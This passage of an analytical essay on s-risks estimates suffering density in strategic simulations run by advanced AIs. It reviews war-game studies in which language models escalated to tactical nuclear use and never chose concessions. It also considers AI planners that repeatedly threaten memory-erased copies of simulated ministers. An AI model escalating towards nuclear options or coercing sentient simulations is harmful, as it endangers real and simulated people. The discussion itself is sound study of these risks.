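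Most negotiations would probably end peacefully without simulations. If each negotiation has a 1% risk of war, and simulating 369 wars removes that risk, bargainers simulate 36,900 wars for every real war they prevent. However, a real war between advanced AIs might be so destructive that preventing it this way would still reduce total suffering. *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni's introduction to risks of suffering on a cosmic scale, recommends research into AI designs that are less prone to destructive conflict. Such designs might also reduce the number of simulated wars, if AIs that don't make threats have less reason to study threats.

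The test counts only suffering. A real war also destroys happy lives and much else of value, which gives most people a further reason to prevent it. DiGiovanni describes moral views that give intense suffering absolute priority, and on those views preventing these other losses couldn't outweigh additional intense suffering in the simulations. The simulations may also be unfair, because the people in the simulated cities suffer for a peace that they will never enjoy.

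A bargainer that cares only about its own payoff will keep simulating wars until a better estimate is no longer worth the computing power. In the example, each side needs about 60 simulated wars to make a deal likely, and it runs the other 309 mainly to get better terms. Whatever A gains from better terms, B loses, so the extra wars add suffering with little or no benefit to the two sides combined.

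## Whether simulated crises end in war

How much fighting a strategic simulation contains depends on what the simulated leaders do once a crisis has begun. A run that begins with a blockade counts as a crisis run even if the neighbour gives in within a week. Nobody can yet simulate real leaders faithfully, but war games have long put people into invented crises, and researchers have recently done the same with language models. These games are evidence about how players choose, and they give no reason to think that present models suffer while playing.

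### Human players

During the Cold War, senior American officials took part in many war games in which nuclear war was possible. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied the declassified records and found that players were reluctant to launch nuclear attacks because they wanted to avoid retaliation, worried about their reputations, or thought conventional weapons would work better. Players who preferred conventional weapons might still fight, so a game without nuclear attacks could still include a large war.

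Some recent games assume from the start that there is a war. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, designed and ran 24 times. CSIS varied the assumptions, using a base scenario, optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, one in which Taiwan fights alone, and one called "Ragnarok". Air & Space Forces Magazine reports high losses in the games. But all 24 games were about an invasion, so they can't show how often a crisis over Taiwan would lead to one.

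For a later series, *Lights Out?*, the think tank CSIS ran 26 games about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. In most of them, the designers chose how far each side would escalate. Small Wars Journal (2025) reproduces part of their scheme, which ranges from a blockade without Chinese military forces to a war in which the United States attacks the Chinese mainland. The designers left out combinations of escalation levels in which the forces were too unequal to be interesting and played 21 games using the rest.

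CSIS concluded that a blockade was likely to grow into a larger conflict in almost every scenario, according to Taiwan News. This judgement deserves some weight because it comes from people who had watched many games. But it doesn't measure how often blockades escalate, because the designers set the level of violence beforehand in most of the games.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, argue that war games give human players a strong bias towards action that they wouldn't have in reality. Both are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. If they are right, the players Pauly studied showed restraint despite this bias.

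### Language models as players

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first large experiments with language models. Eight copies of a model each led an invented country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike, while another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, starting from an invasion, a cyberattack or a neutral situation. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases the countries used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, according to a summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

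Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a US-China crisis game with no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their answers shifted when the scenario changed. Both of these early studies used models now several generations old.

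The most alarming results come from Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action that didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

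In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played against itself, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. The table shows how often each model reached each level, as a share of its 14 appearances. A model's game against itself counts as two appearances.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
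|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. When one side made a move at the nuclear level, which includes signalling, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. This fell to 18% after moves at the level of tactical nuclear use or above.

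The figure of 20 games out of 21 is less extreme than it sounds, because each game gave the players many chances to use nuclear weapons. An average game had about 16 turns, in which the two sides made about 31 choices in total. Four of the 30 options were actual nuclear attacks, so two players choosing at random would launch at least one in about 99% of such games. But random players would also make a concession on more than a quarter of their choices, and the models never made one.

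Jensen and colleagues, researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested individual decisions instead. International relations experts wrote 76 scenarios about nuclear escalation, and the researchers asked eight language models what a country should do. The models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, but it also recommended not escalating most often, at 58%.

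These results conflict less with Payne's than they seem to. If a player independently chose a nuclear attack in 1.9% of its decisions, about 45% of games with 31 decisions would contain at least one attack. Simulations of long crises would also involve many decisions, so even a small chance of disaster at each one could make most runs end in disaster. The rest of the gap between the results must come from differences in the models, scenarios or rules.

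League and Dawson got a different result with AI players in a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The players set their own aims and could make any move they liked. In the first version, they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The second version gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players didn't even carry out demonstrations. Then League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. The researchers ran each version only a few times, so the results suggest an explanation but don't establish it.

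### Scenarios that start near war

Simulated leaders may escalate more than real ones partly because the scenario puts them in a desperate position. All seven of Payne's scenarios begin with a serious confrontation, and several include warnings that backing down would bring further losses. In one, the enemy seems about to launch a nuclear attack, and the player is told that success requires "decisive nuclear action". Real leaders sometimes face such claims, but they can doubt the intelligence or wait for more, which a player who takes the scenario as fact has little reason to do.

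Scenario deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 escalate much further. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline, and in all eight of its appearances in games with one. Its typical highest move rose from deploying tactical nuclear weapons in games without a deadline to threatening cities in games with one. Claude usually reached a similar level in both kinds of game.

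But Payne used different scenarios for the games with deadlines and those without. The deadline games included the expected nuclear attack, a threat to overthrow the player's government, and a winner-take-all contest for minerals. He acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

Jensen and colleagues added two sentences to an otherwise unchanged scenario, one saying that the country's survival was in danger and the other raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This significantly increased the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points, and didn't significantly reduce it for any model. Wording that adds pressure can therefore push some models towards nuclear options, although the effect was much smaller than the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour under Payne's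 deadlines.

Whether a simulated crisis ends in war depends on the players and their goals as well as the starting position. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment from the neutral starting point, using the small model Mistral-7B. With the original instructions, each of the eight countries took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions in 14 days, or roughly two in total for every three simulations. League and Dawson's players, by contrast, began in a militarised crisis and twice avoided war.

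### Moves and rules that favour force

Players can also escalate because the game gives them few other ways to succeed. Of Payne's 30 options, 17 involved using, threatening or displaying military force, four involved diplomatic or economic pressure, eight involved giving something up, and one was a return to the starting position. None was a trade that might benefit both sides, so the power in the land dispute could not have offered to buy the strip.

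The scoring also favoured force. Each action had an escalation value, and on each turn the side whose action had the higher value gained territory in proportion to the gap. If one side began a ground advance (70) while the other imposed limited sanctions (20), the first side gained territory based on a gap of 50. If the second side had proposed a ceasefire (−15) instead, the gap would have been 85. The players couldn't see these values, but they could see the results of earlier turns.

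Under another rule, a threat against cities gained no more territory than a lesser nuclear threat until one side had reached the level of tactical nuclear use. A player who wanted its largest threats to count therefore had a reason to reach that level first. Players could win by gaining enough territory, and they got no credit for avoiding civilian deaths. Under such rules, the complete absence of concessions is weak evidence of what the models would do in a dispute where both sides could gain from peace.

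The game also included accidents, which gave each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe and never made an action milder. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars happened because an accident escalated a less extreme action it had chosen. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post about the study, focuses on this rule. Accidents do happen in real crises, but if a simulation has too many or too few of them, its rate of war will also be wrong.

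The one direct test of whether a fixed list of options distorts the answers comes from Jensen and colleagues, who repeated some of their questions with a "None of the above" option that let the models write their own recommendation. In the escalation scenarios, the models used it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all the topics in the study, which also included arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, they wrote 40 recommendations. Of these, 28 resembled the option that the same model usually chose. Of the other 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful.

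The list of options therefore seems to make a modest difference when a model answers a single question. It could matter more in a long game, where an early compromise might prevent all the later moves. League and Dawson's players had no list and twice avoided war, but they also set their own goals, so it isn't clear which of these mattered. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one scenario with a single model, varying the form of the moves and the source of the goals separately.

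### Players trained on writing about conflict

Language models learn from human writing, and strategists write far more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) consider this a plausible reason for the escalation in Payne's games. They add that governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them. Officials express more doubt in private, but much less of that doubt reaches the training data. A model could therefore learn an inaccurate picture of how leaders decide.

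League and Dawson give a small example of a model apparently repeating history instead of responding to the situation. In a set of games about the Napoleonic wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier. Such a model would not help a strategist work out what Napoleon would have done if 1811 had gone differently.

The language a model reasons in can also matter. Jensen and colleagues cite Touchent's finding that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese rather than English. This fits the idea that models learn attitudes from their training texts, though it doesn't show which texts are responsible.

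Comparing models with and without further training also provides some evidence. Elbaum and Panter note that GPT-4-Base escalated more than the other four models in Rivera and colleagues' experiment. It was the only model whose developers hadn't trained it further on human judgements of its answers, so its behaviour was presumably closest to what it had learned from the original texts. However, Rivera and colleagues also gave it less information about earlier moves, so the difference in training may not be the only reason it escalated more.

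A tendency to escalate that a model learned from text can be easy to change. Elbaum and Panter scored each country's actions on a scale from −2, for actions such as starting peace talks, to 60, for a nuclear attack. The average was 6.37 with the original instructions. When they asked the model to write down some de-escalation strategies before acting, the average fell to 2.76 and nuclear actions disappeared. When they instead asked it to balance its goals against the risk of provoking others, the average fell to 4.61.

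Lowering the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a language model picks its next word, also reduced escalation without any change in wording. The average score fell from 6.37 at a temperature of 1 to 3.33 at nearly 0. Some of the escalation may therefore have come from stray choices, which can raise the average considerably because the scale gives a nuclear attack 60 points. Elbaum and Panter tested only one small model, with ten simulations for each setting, and some escalation remained in every version.

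Training on similar writing also can't explain why models differ so much. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, one model recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use in 8% of its answers and another in 23%. The models gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. A planner who used one of them to represent a rival's leader would get a wide range of behaviour that revealed little about that leader.

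### What a more accurate simulator would change

An advanced planner would have strong reasons to remove most of these errors. It would want simulated leaders to behave like real ones, not like characters in books about deterrence. It would let them propose any deal real leaders might think of, and base the consequences of each move on a model of the world instead of a formula that rewards force. If real leaders are as reluctant to use nuclear weapons as the officials in Pauly's games, an accurate simulator would produce fewer nuclear wars than Payne's games do.

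A planner may well start its runs in a crisis because its decisions matter most then, and a more accurate simulator wouldn't change that. Suppose a crisis between two neighbours breaks out once in 100 years, and 5% of crises lead to war. A perfect simulator would produce about one war in every 2,000 one-year runs started on ordinary days, but about 50 in every 1,000 started in a crisis. If the simulated leaders were so warlike that half of all crises led to war, those 1,000 crisis runs would produce about 500 wars. Correcting the leaders' behaviour would remove about 450 of them, but the other 50 would remain, and all 1,000 runs would still contain a crisis.

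Some of the pressure that looks artificial in today's games would also remain. In League and Dawson's third version, fighting followed when Red had to resolve the dispute on its own terms. A planner that really had this goal would give it to its simulated self, and the resulting wars wouldn't be errors. Likewise, if the power plans to give its neighbour ten days to accept an offer, an accurate simulation has to include that deadline.

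Making simulations more accurate could even increase the amount of war in them. The officials in Pauly's games knew that their careers and reputations would continue after the game, so they may have been more careful than a leader who expects to be overthrown. But Payne suggests that the human taboo against nuclear weapons may depend partly on fear, which language models might lack. If he is right, a simulator that left out fear would predict too many nuclear wars, and an accurate one would have to represent the leaders' fear in some way.

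A planner would also struggle to tell when its simulated leaders had become accurate. League and Dawson point out that running the same model thousands of times gives a precise answer but doesn't reveal a bias that all the runs share. The planner could find such a bias by comparing its predictions with real disputes, but only for kinds of dispute that have already happened.

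## How much suffering crisis runs add to a simulated population

The suffering density of a set of runs depends on how much time the inhabitants spend living through wars and how much worse the wars make that time.

To calculate it, divide the simulated time into types, such as peace and war, and give each type an average suffering rate r. Then weight each rate by the amount of experience behind it:

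suffering density = Σ(n × m × t × r) / Σ(n × m × t)

Here n is the number of runs that include this type of period, m is the number of sentient inhabitants in each of those runs, and t is the number of years each run spends on it. The product n × m × t is the total number of person-years that sentient inhabitants spend in such periods.

Suppose, for illustration, that the rate is 0.1 in peace and 0.3 in war, on a scale from 0 (no suffering) to 1 (the worst suffering anyone could feel). The table shows what these rates imply for 100 runs with equal populations.

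| Set of runs | Crisis share | Years of war | Suffering density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run lasts 20 years, and half contain a two-year war | 50% | 100 of 2,000 | 0.11 |
| Half are two-year wars, and half are 20 years of peace | 50% | 100 of 1,100 | 0.118 |
| Every run is a two-year war | 100% | 200 of 200 | 0.30 |

The first two sets contain the same 50 wars. Density is higher in the second only because the planner leaves out the peaceful years around each war.

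Run length can matter more than the crisis share. If every run in the first set contained a two-year war, the crisis share would double to 100%, but the density would rise only from 0.11 to 0.12. If the planner then cut each run down to its war years, the crisis share would stay at 100% and the density would rise to 0.30. In a mixture like the second set, 91% of the runs would have to be wars for the density to reach 0.20.

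The planner's question determines which set a real programme would resemble. A bargainer estimating who would win a war would make runs like those in the third set, while a planner testing whether a treaty will last needs long runs like those in the first.

For a war to raise the average rate of suffering much, it also has to be bad for most of the people in the run. Suppose the power that wants its neighbour's land simulates its own public too, has four times as many people as the neighbour, and fights entirely on the neighbour's soil. If its own people still suffer at the peacetime rate of 0.1 while the neighbour's people suffer at 0.3, the average during the war is only 0.14.

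### How much worse war is than peace

The assumption that war triples the suffering rate fits one kind of evidence, the prevalence of mental disorders, fairly well. *New WHO prevalence estimates of mental disorders in conflict settings* (Charlson, van Ommeren and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies covering 39 countries. It estimated that 22.1% of people in places with a conflict in the previous ten years had depression, an anxiety disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia at any given time. The worldwide figure is about 7%, so the ratio is about three to one, with a range of 2.6 to 3.6 if only the uncertainty in the 22.1% is counted.

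The gap is wider when each case is weighted by how disabling it is. Charlson and colleagues estimate the burden of depression at 24.8 years lived with disability per 1,000 people in conflict-affected populations, compared with 4.6 worldwide. For anxiety disorders, the figures are 23.2 and 3.5. Both burdens are between five and seven times as high in conflict-affected populations as worldwide. If war were six times as bad as peace, the density would be 0.125 in the first set of runs, about 0.145 in the second and 0.60 in the third.

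But these ratios compare the whole world with countries that have had a war, and some of those countries would have had more mental illness than average even without the war. Charlson and colleagues also mix people in an ongoing war with people whose war ended nine years ago, which may make war look less harmful than it is. They found only two studies of schizophrenia in conflict-affected populations, with rates of 0.34% in Timor-Leste and 4.1% among displaced people in South Darfur, so they assumed that schizophrenia and bipolar disorder are no more common in war than elsewhere. This assumption probably makes their total too low.

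Comparing one country before and after an invasion avoids some of these problems. Gallup's *State of the World's Emotional Health 2025* (2025) reports that in 2021, 31% of Ukrainians had worried during much of the previous day. The share rose to 52% after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 and reached 57% in 2025, 1.8 times the 2021 level. If suffering as a whole rose by that factor, the density would be about 0.104 in the first set of runs, 0.107 in the second and 0.18 in the third.

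Other emotions changed less clearly. Evans and Ray (2024), in *Ukrainians Less Hopeful About the Future*, say that stress, worry, sadness and anger all rose sharply when the war started. But in August 2024, 33% of Ukrainians reported stress, slightly below that year's world average of 37%. Sadness, at 38%, was well above the world average of 26%.

Worry can also be very common without a war. It reached 65% in Lebanon in 2019, during the country's economic collapse, and 61% in peaceful Malta in 2024. Gallup's *State of the World's Emotional Health 2026* (2026) puts the world average for 2025 at 38%. A simulated financial collapse may therefore add as much everyday worry as a simulated invasion.

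Gallup found that sadness, worry and anger were more common in countries with more violence and conflict, even after adjusting for national income. The link between violence and physical pain disappeared after this adjustment. Some of the apparent difference between war and peace is therefore a difference between poor and rich countries, and a planner simulating a war between two rich countries shouldn't expect to see that part.

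### What people at war say about their lives

Gallup also asks people to rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst life possible for them, to 10, the best. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026) average the answers from 2023 to 2025 in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, a chapter of the *World Happiness Report*.

| Country or territory | Average life rating |
|---|---|
| Finland (highest) | 7.76 |
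| Israel | 7.19 |
| Russia | 5.83 |
| Palestine | 4.69 |
| Ukraine | 4.66 |
| Morocco | 4.65 |
| Yemen | 3.53 |
| Botswana | 3.46 |
| Afghanistan (lowest) | 1.45 |

The ratings only partly support the claim by Richard Layard, one of the report's editors, that conflict is "the absolute destroyer of happiness" (Deseret News, 2026). Ukraine is level with Morocco, Yemen is level with Botswana, and Israel ranks eighth in the world despite being at war for much of the period. Eight countries' ratings have fallen by more than a point since 2006–2010. Helliwell and colleagues say most of these countries are in or near zones of major conflict, but the eight include Malawi and Botswana and do not include Ukraine.

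The table probably understates the effect of war. Averaging over three years reduces the apparent effect of sudden disasters, as Helliwell and colleagues acknowledge, and the result also depends on when the interviewers visited. Sudan and Syria are missing from the ranking.

Ukrainians also give very different answers to different questions. According to Korabelov.info's *71% of Ukrainians said they were happy*, a poll by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology in May and June 2026 found that 71% considered themselves happy, up from 58% in December 2024. Yet Gradus' *Fewer Donations, Unwavering Trust in the AFU, and Fears and Hopes* (2026) reports that 75% of those it surveyed in February 2026 described their quality of life as low, up from 65% in June 2024. Over roughly the same period, then, reported happiness rose while people's view of their conditions got worse. Morale may explain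 part of this. *A grim reality and a brighter future* (2026), an analysis from the Polish research institute OSW, warns that wartime polls can help create the mood they report.

Hope may also help people bear a war. RFBerlin's *Four Years On* (2026) reports that in 2021, Ukrainians expected their lives in five years to be about one point better than their present lives. After the invasion they rated their present lives lower, but the gap grew to more than three points. Evans and Ray found that the expected rating had slipped from 7.9 in 2022 to 6.9 in 2024, and that people who wanted to fight until victory rated their present lives higher than those who preferred to negotiate. Hope might help simulated people in the same way, even if the planner intends to switch them off before the future they hope for arrives.

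### Extreme suffering

These measures provide little information about the worst experiences in a war. Gallup classifies people as "suffering" if they rate both their present life and their expected life in five years at 4 or lower. Someone who is poor and expects no improvement can meet that definition as easily as someone being tortured. The questions about emotions allow only yes or no answers, so someone who worried about the electricity bill all day counts the same as someone who spent the day under shellfire.

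The surveys also tend to miss the people who are worst off. They can't record how people felt in the hours before they died. Gallup also leaves out areas that are too dangerous for its interviewers, along with children under 15, homeless people and anyone in group quarters, which would include barracks and prisons. Its 2023 and 2024 surveys in Ukraine left out occupied territory with 10% to 12% of the population.

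Diagnoses leave out suffering that isn't part of a mental disorder. A man trapped under rubble for two days may be in agony without having a disorder, and so may a starving child. Averages over a whole population also hide groups who suffer far more than the rest. *The Mental Health Costs of Armed Conflicts*, a 2023 review of earlier reviews, describes one on civilian survivors of sexual violence in war, in which rates across the underlying studies ranged from 3.1% to 75.9% for post-traumatic stress disorder and from 8.8% to 76.5% for depression. The ranges are wide partly because the studies used different samples and methods.

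These gaps matter most to people who think that a minute of agony is much worse than many minutes of mild distress. Suppose people spend 0.1% of their time in extreme suffering during peace and 3% during war. At a rate of 1, this supplies 0.001 of the peacetime average of 0.1 and 0.03 of the wartime average of 0.3. If extreme suffering counts k times as much as before, the two rates become

peace: 0.099 + 0.001k  
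war: 0.27 + 0.03k

The table shows the density of each set of runs as a multiple of the peacetime rate under the same weighting.

| Set of runs | No extra weight | Weight of 10 | Weight of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year runs, half with a two-year war | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.77 |
| Half two-year wars, half 20 years of peace | 1.18 | 1.38 | 2.40 |
| Only war years | 3.00 | 5.23 | 16.4 |

With a weight of 100, even the first set is 77% worse than peace. On moral views that give extreme suffering absolute priority, only extreme suffering counts, so the multiples would be about 2.5, 3.6 and 30.

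These results depend on assuming that extreme suffering is 30 times as common in war as in peace. If it were only three times as common, giving it extra weight would leave the gap between war and peace unchanged. If it took up 1% of people's time in both, a weight of 100 would shrink the gap, making war only 18% worse than peace. People also suffer extremely in peacetime, for example from painful illness and domestic abuse. Battles, sieges and occupations probably cause more extreme suffering than an ordinary year does, but the surveys above can't show how much more.

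### Crisis runs that add little suffering

Some crisis runs contain almost no war, because the planner has its answer as soon as war breaks out and stops the run there, as Turchin and colleagues would expect. Suppose half of 100 runs last 20 peaceful years, and the other half stop when war breaks out after ten years. The crisis share is 50%, but the density is still 0.1. If the last six months before each war were tense enough to double the suffering rate, the density would rise only to about 0.102.

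Even a population on the brink of war may not be especially distressed. In 2021, the last year before the full-scale invasion, 31% of Ukrainians reported worry. This is only one case, and a public that had already received an ultimatum would presumably be more frightened.

A planner can also model a country's leaders without its civilians. Suppose it makes 1,000 two-year crisis runs, each with 40 sentient ministers and generals, and one 20-year baseline run with 10 million sentient people. The crisis runs total 80,000 person-years, compared with 200 million in the baseline run. The density therefore stays at about 0.1, even though more than 99.9% of the runs are crisis runs.

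If the planner never models the public in detail, only the leaders' experiences count. The density of suffering could then be low, because leaders usually direct a war from somewhere safe, or high, because the enemy is trying to kill them. Civilian surveys are a poor guide in either case.

Recording casualties only as statistics lowers the density of suffering when it leaves out the people who suffer most. For example, a planner might simulate a city's healthy residents in full and record the wounded only as a number. A planner interested in how many soldiers remain fit to fight could easily do this, because it only needs to count the wounded. If the planner instead simulates one resident in every thousand, chosen at random, total suffering falls by a factor of a thousand but its density doesn't change.

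### Aftermaths, repetition and uneven detail

A war's aftermath can add more suffering than the war itself. Suppose that in the first set of runs each war is followed by ten years of poverty and grief, during which the suffering rate is 0.2. Compared with a peaceful run, the war itself adds 0.4 per person, because it raises the rate by 0.2 for two years. The aftermath adds 1.0, because it raises the rate by 0.1 for ten years. Including the aftermath raises the density of the whole set from 0.11 to 0.135.

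Afghanistan is an extreme example of a bad aftermath. In 2018, during the war between the government and the Taliban, Afghans gave their lives an average rating of 2.7, according to Gallup. The Taliban won in 2021, and most of the fighting stopped. KabulNow's *Most people in Afghanistan consider their lives as suffering, Gallop poll reveals* (2023) reports that Gallup classified 94% of Afghans as suffering that year and 98% a year later. In 2023, the last year in which a survey was possible, the average rating was 1.45, according to the *World Happiness Report*. Women gave their lives 1.26 and men 1.63. A planner that stopped simulating Afghanistan when the fighting ended would have missed the period that Afghans rated worst, although the economic collapse and the new government's restrictions on women may explain more of it than the war does.

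Other countries recover. Kosovo, which was at war in the late 1990s, now ranks 16th in the world for life ratings, just ahead of Germany. Bosnia and Herzegovina, whose war ended in 1995, has had one of the five largest rises in life ratings since 2006–2010. A very long run could therefore include enough recovery to bring its density of suffering back down.

Repeated coercion of one mind could push density much higher. To find out which threat would make a particular minister give way, a planner could restore the same saved copy of the minister for each new threat and watch for an hour. Suppose the planner has also simulated 20 ordinary years of this minister's life at a rate of 0.1, and the rate under threat is 0.6. Ten thousand threats would add 1.1 years of experience and raise the density of the whole programme to about 0.13. A million threats would add 114 years and raise it to about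 0.53.

If the minister remembered the earlier threats, the rate might change, because fear could build up or the minister could stop taking the threats seriously. The second possibility gives the planner a reason to erase the memory each time, since a minister who knows it is an exercise is no use for predicting what the real one would do.

But the total is small. A million simulations of a threat to one minister add up to fewer person-years than one day in a simulated town of 100,000 people.

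Uneven detail could affect a whole population. To save computing power, a planner might represent quiet years mostly with statistics and model individual people only when a crisis begins. Suppose that in the first set of runs, only 1% of the inhabitants are modeled in enough detail to be sentient in peacetime, but all of them are during the war. War then makes up 84% of all experience, and the density rises from 0.11 to about 0.27, even though the crisis share and the length of the runs stay the same.

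The planner may also simulate the places with fighting in more detail. Evans and Ray found that Ukrainians closest to the front in the east rated their present lives lower than people elsewhere did. At least half of people in the east and north had sometimes been unable to afford food in the past year, compared with 45% nationally. The difference is modest, but a planner studying a siege would need to model places that Gallup's interviewers couldn't reach.

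### Deaths

Deaths reduce the total time a population experiences, so they can raise suffering density while total suffering falls. If 1,000 people live through a two-year war and then 18 years of peace, and nobody dies, their total suffering is 2,400 and their density is 0.12. If half of them die on the last day of the war, total suffering drops to 1,500 because the dead don't experience the ordinary troubles of peacetime. The density rises to about 0.136 because the war now makes up a larger share of the time people experience. If grief also doubled the survivors' suffering rate for the remaining 18 years, the total would return to 2,400 and the density would reach about 0.22.

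Switching off the run at the end of the war has the same effect on these figures as killing everyone that day. Total suffering falls to 600, and density rises to 0.30. A planner could instead lower the density by letting every run continue through another century of peace, but at a peacetime rate of 0.1, that would add 10,000 to total suffering for the same 1,000 people.

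## Comparison with simulations run for other purposes

Whether strategic simulations are unusually bad depends on what else people or AIs would simulate. The most important factors for each purpose are who chooses the content and whether the inhabitants need to feel pain. A strategist will often need them to feel it, because frightened and hungry people behave differently from comfortable ones, while a game designer may only need something that looks like pain.

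The table below compares simulations run for other purposes with strategic simulations that consist only of wars and similar crises. Its ratings of how bad an average hour inside each would be are judgements, because Saad's list of potentially catastrophic simulations, in his report for the Sentience Institute, doesn't rank them that way.

| Purpose | Likely suffering density | Main reason | Main uncertainty |
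|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful history | Probably lower | Most years are not war years | How bad ordinary life was in the past |
| Evolution and wild nature | Could be higher or lower | Most animals may die soon after birth | Which animals can feel, and how long dying takes |
| Entertainment | Could be higher or lower | Games favour conflict, but fake victims may be enough | Whether convincing characters have to be sentient |
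| Scientific and medical experiments | Usually lower | Researchers can often use subjects that can't suffer | How many experiments need real distress |
| Virtual workplaces | Probably lower | Workers in agony are rarely useful | Whether anxious workers produce more |
| Worlds built for enjoyment | Much lower | Designers remove suffering where they can | Whether these worlds also need less fortunate inhabitants |
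| Threats and cruelty | Higher | The makers want the suffering | How many actors would make them |

### History

An ancestor simulation is one that an advanced civilization makes of its own past. If it is faithful, its makers don't choose how much misery it contains, because it has to match what happened. Suppose hunger, disease and the deaths of children gave ordinary life in most past centuries a suffering rate of 0.2, twice the peacetime rate used so far. Suppose also that war doubled the rate to 0.4 and that people lived through war a tenth of the time. The density for all of history would then be 0.22.

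A set of runs containing only modern wars would have a density of suffering of 0.30, somewhat higher than that of history in this example. But the set of 20-year runs in which half contained a two-year war had a density of only 0.11, half that of history. Strategic simulations are therefore probably denser in suffering than faithful history if the planner confines them to crises, but they may well be less dense if they continue through years of modern peace.

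However, simulators may not want to simulate all of history. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, expects them to be especially interested in the period just before a civilization colonizes space, because it affects so much of what follows. He also expects many simulations to be short, partly because errors build up in a long one and it drifts further from the real past. If a historian simulated only sieges, those simulations would cause about as much suffering per hour as a strategist's simulations of sieges.

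Simulators might also leave out suffering. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, mentions that they could skip parts of people's mental lives and give them false memories of the experiences they would normally have had. If the simulators skipped everything painful, nobody in that world would ever suffer, and all memories of suffering would be illusions. Bostrom offers this as a possible but farfetched solution to the problem of evil, and adds that a person can take it seriously only while not suffering.

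A historian could use this trick more easily than a strategist. If records show who survived a siege and what they did afterwards, the historian can write memories that fit them. A strategist simulates a siege because it doesn't know what the survivors will do, and it can't write their memories until it has worked out what the siege did to them. It could copy the memories from an earlier run, but someone may have suffered during that run.

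Bostrom also considers whether advanced civilizations might all ban ancestor simulations because of the suffering inside them. He isn't convinced. Most people think it is good that humanity exists, so it isn't clear that creating a human race is immoral. A ban would also have to stop every individual with the means and desire to run such a simulation.

### Evolution and wild nature

In his essay on space colonization, Tomasik says that simulated nature could contain vast numbers of wild animals, most of which would die painfully soon after birth. Future simulators might model evolution on other planets, organisms that never existed, or wilderness they find beautiful. Sotala and Gloor likewise warn that simulating the history of life on Earth could repeat the suffering of its wild animals.

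The density is an average over time, not over animals, so it can be low or high even if most animals die painfully. Suppose a fish has 1,000 young, of which 998 die after one day and two live for a year, and the ordinary suffering rate is 0.1. If the 998 spend only their last hour in the worst agony, the density for the whole brood is about 0.12. If they starve all day at a rate of 0.8, it is about 0.50. The density of the war-only runs, 0.30, is between these figures, so strategic simulations are not clearly denser than simulations of nature. If newly hatched fish can't feel anything, their deaths add nothing to either figure.

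Animals may also feel less than humans do. In the 2016 paper, Tomasik weights experience by how sentient a creature is, and gives the example of a fly with one hundredth of a human's sentience. For illustration, he supposes that even after this weighting, a simulated Earth might contain 10,000 units of wild-animal experience for every unit of human experience. In that world, a war that raised the human suffering rate from 0.1 to 0.3 would raise the overall density of suffering by only 0.00002.

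If a strategist simulated its neighbour's forests and seas in full, the density would depend almost entirely on the animals. It would usually have little reason to do this, since a few numbers for harvests and fish stocks would be enough to predict a war. Tomasik says that an accurate simulation might need to include every living cell on the planet, but he also thinks that simulators might be able to use crude models of processes such as plankton growth, or reuse results from earlier simulations.

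### Entertainment

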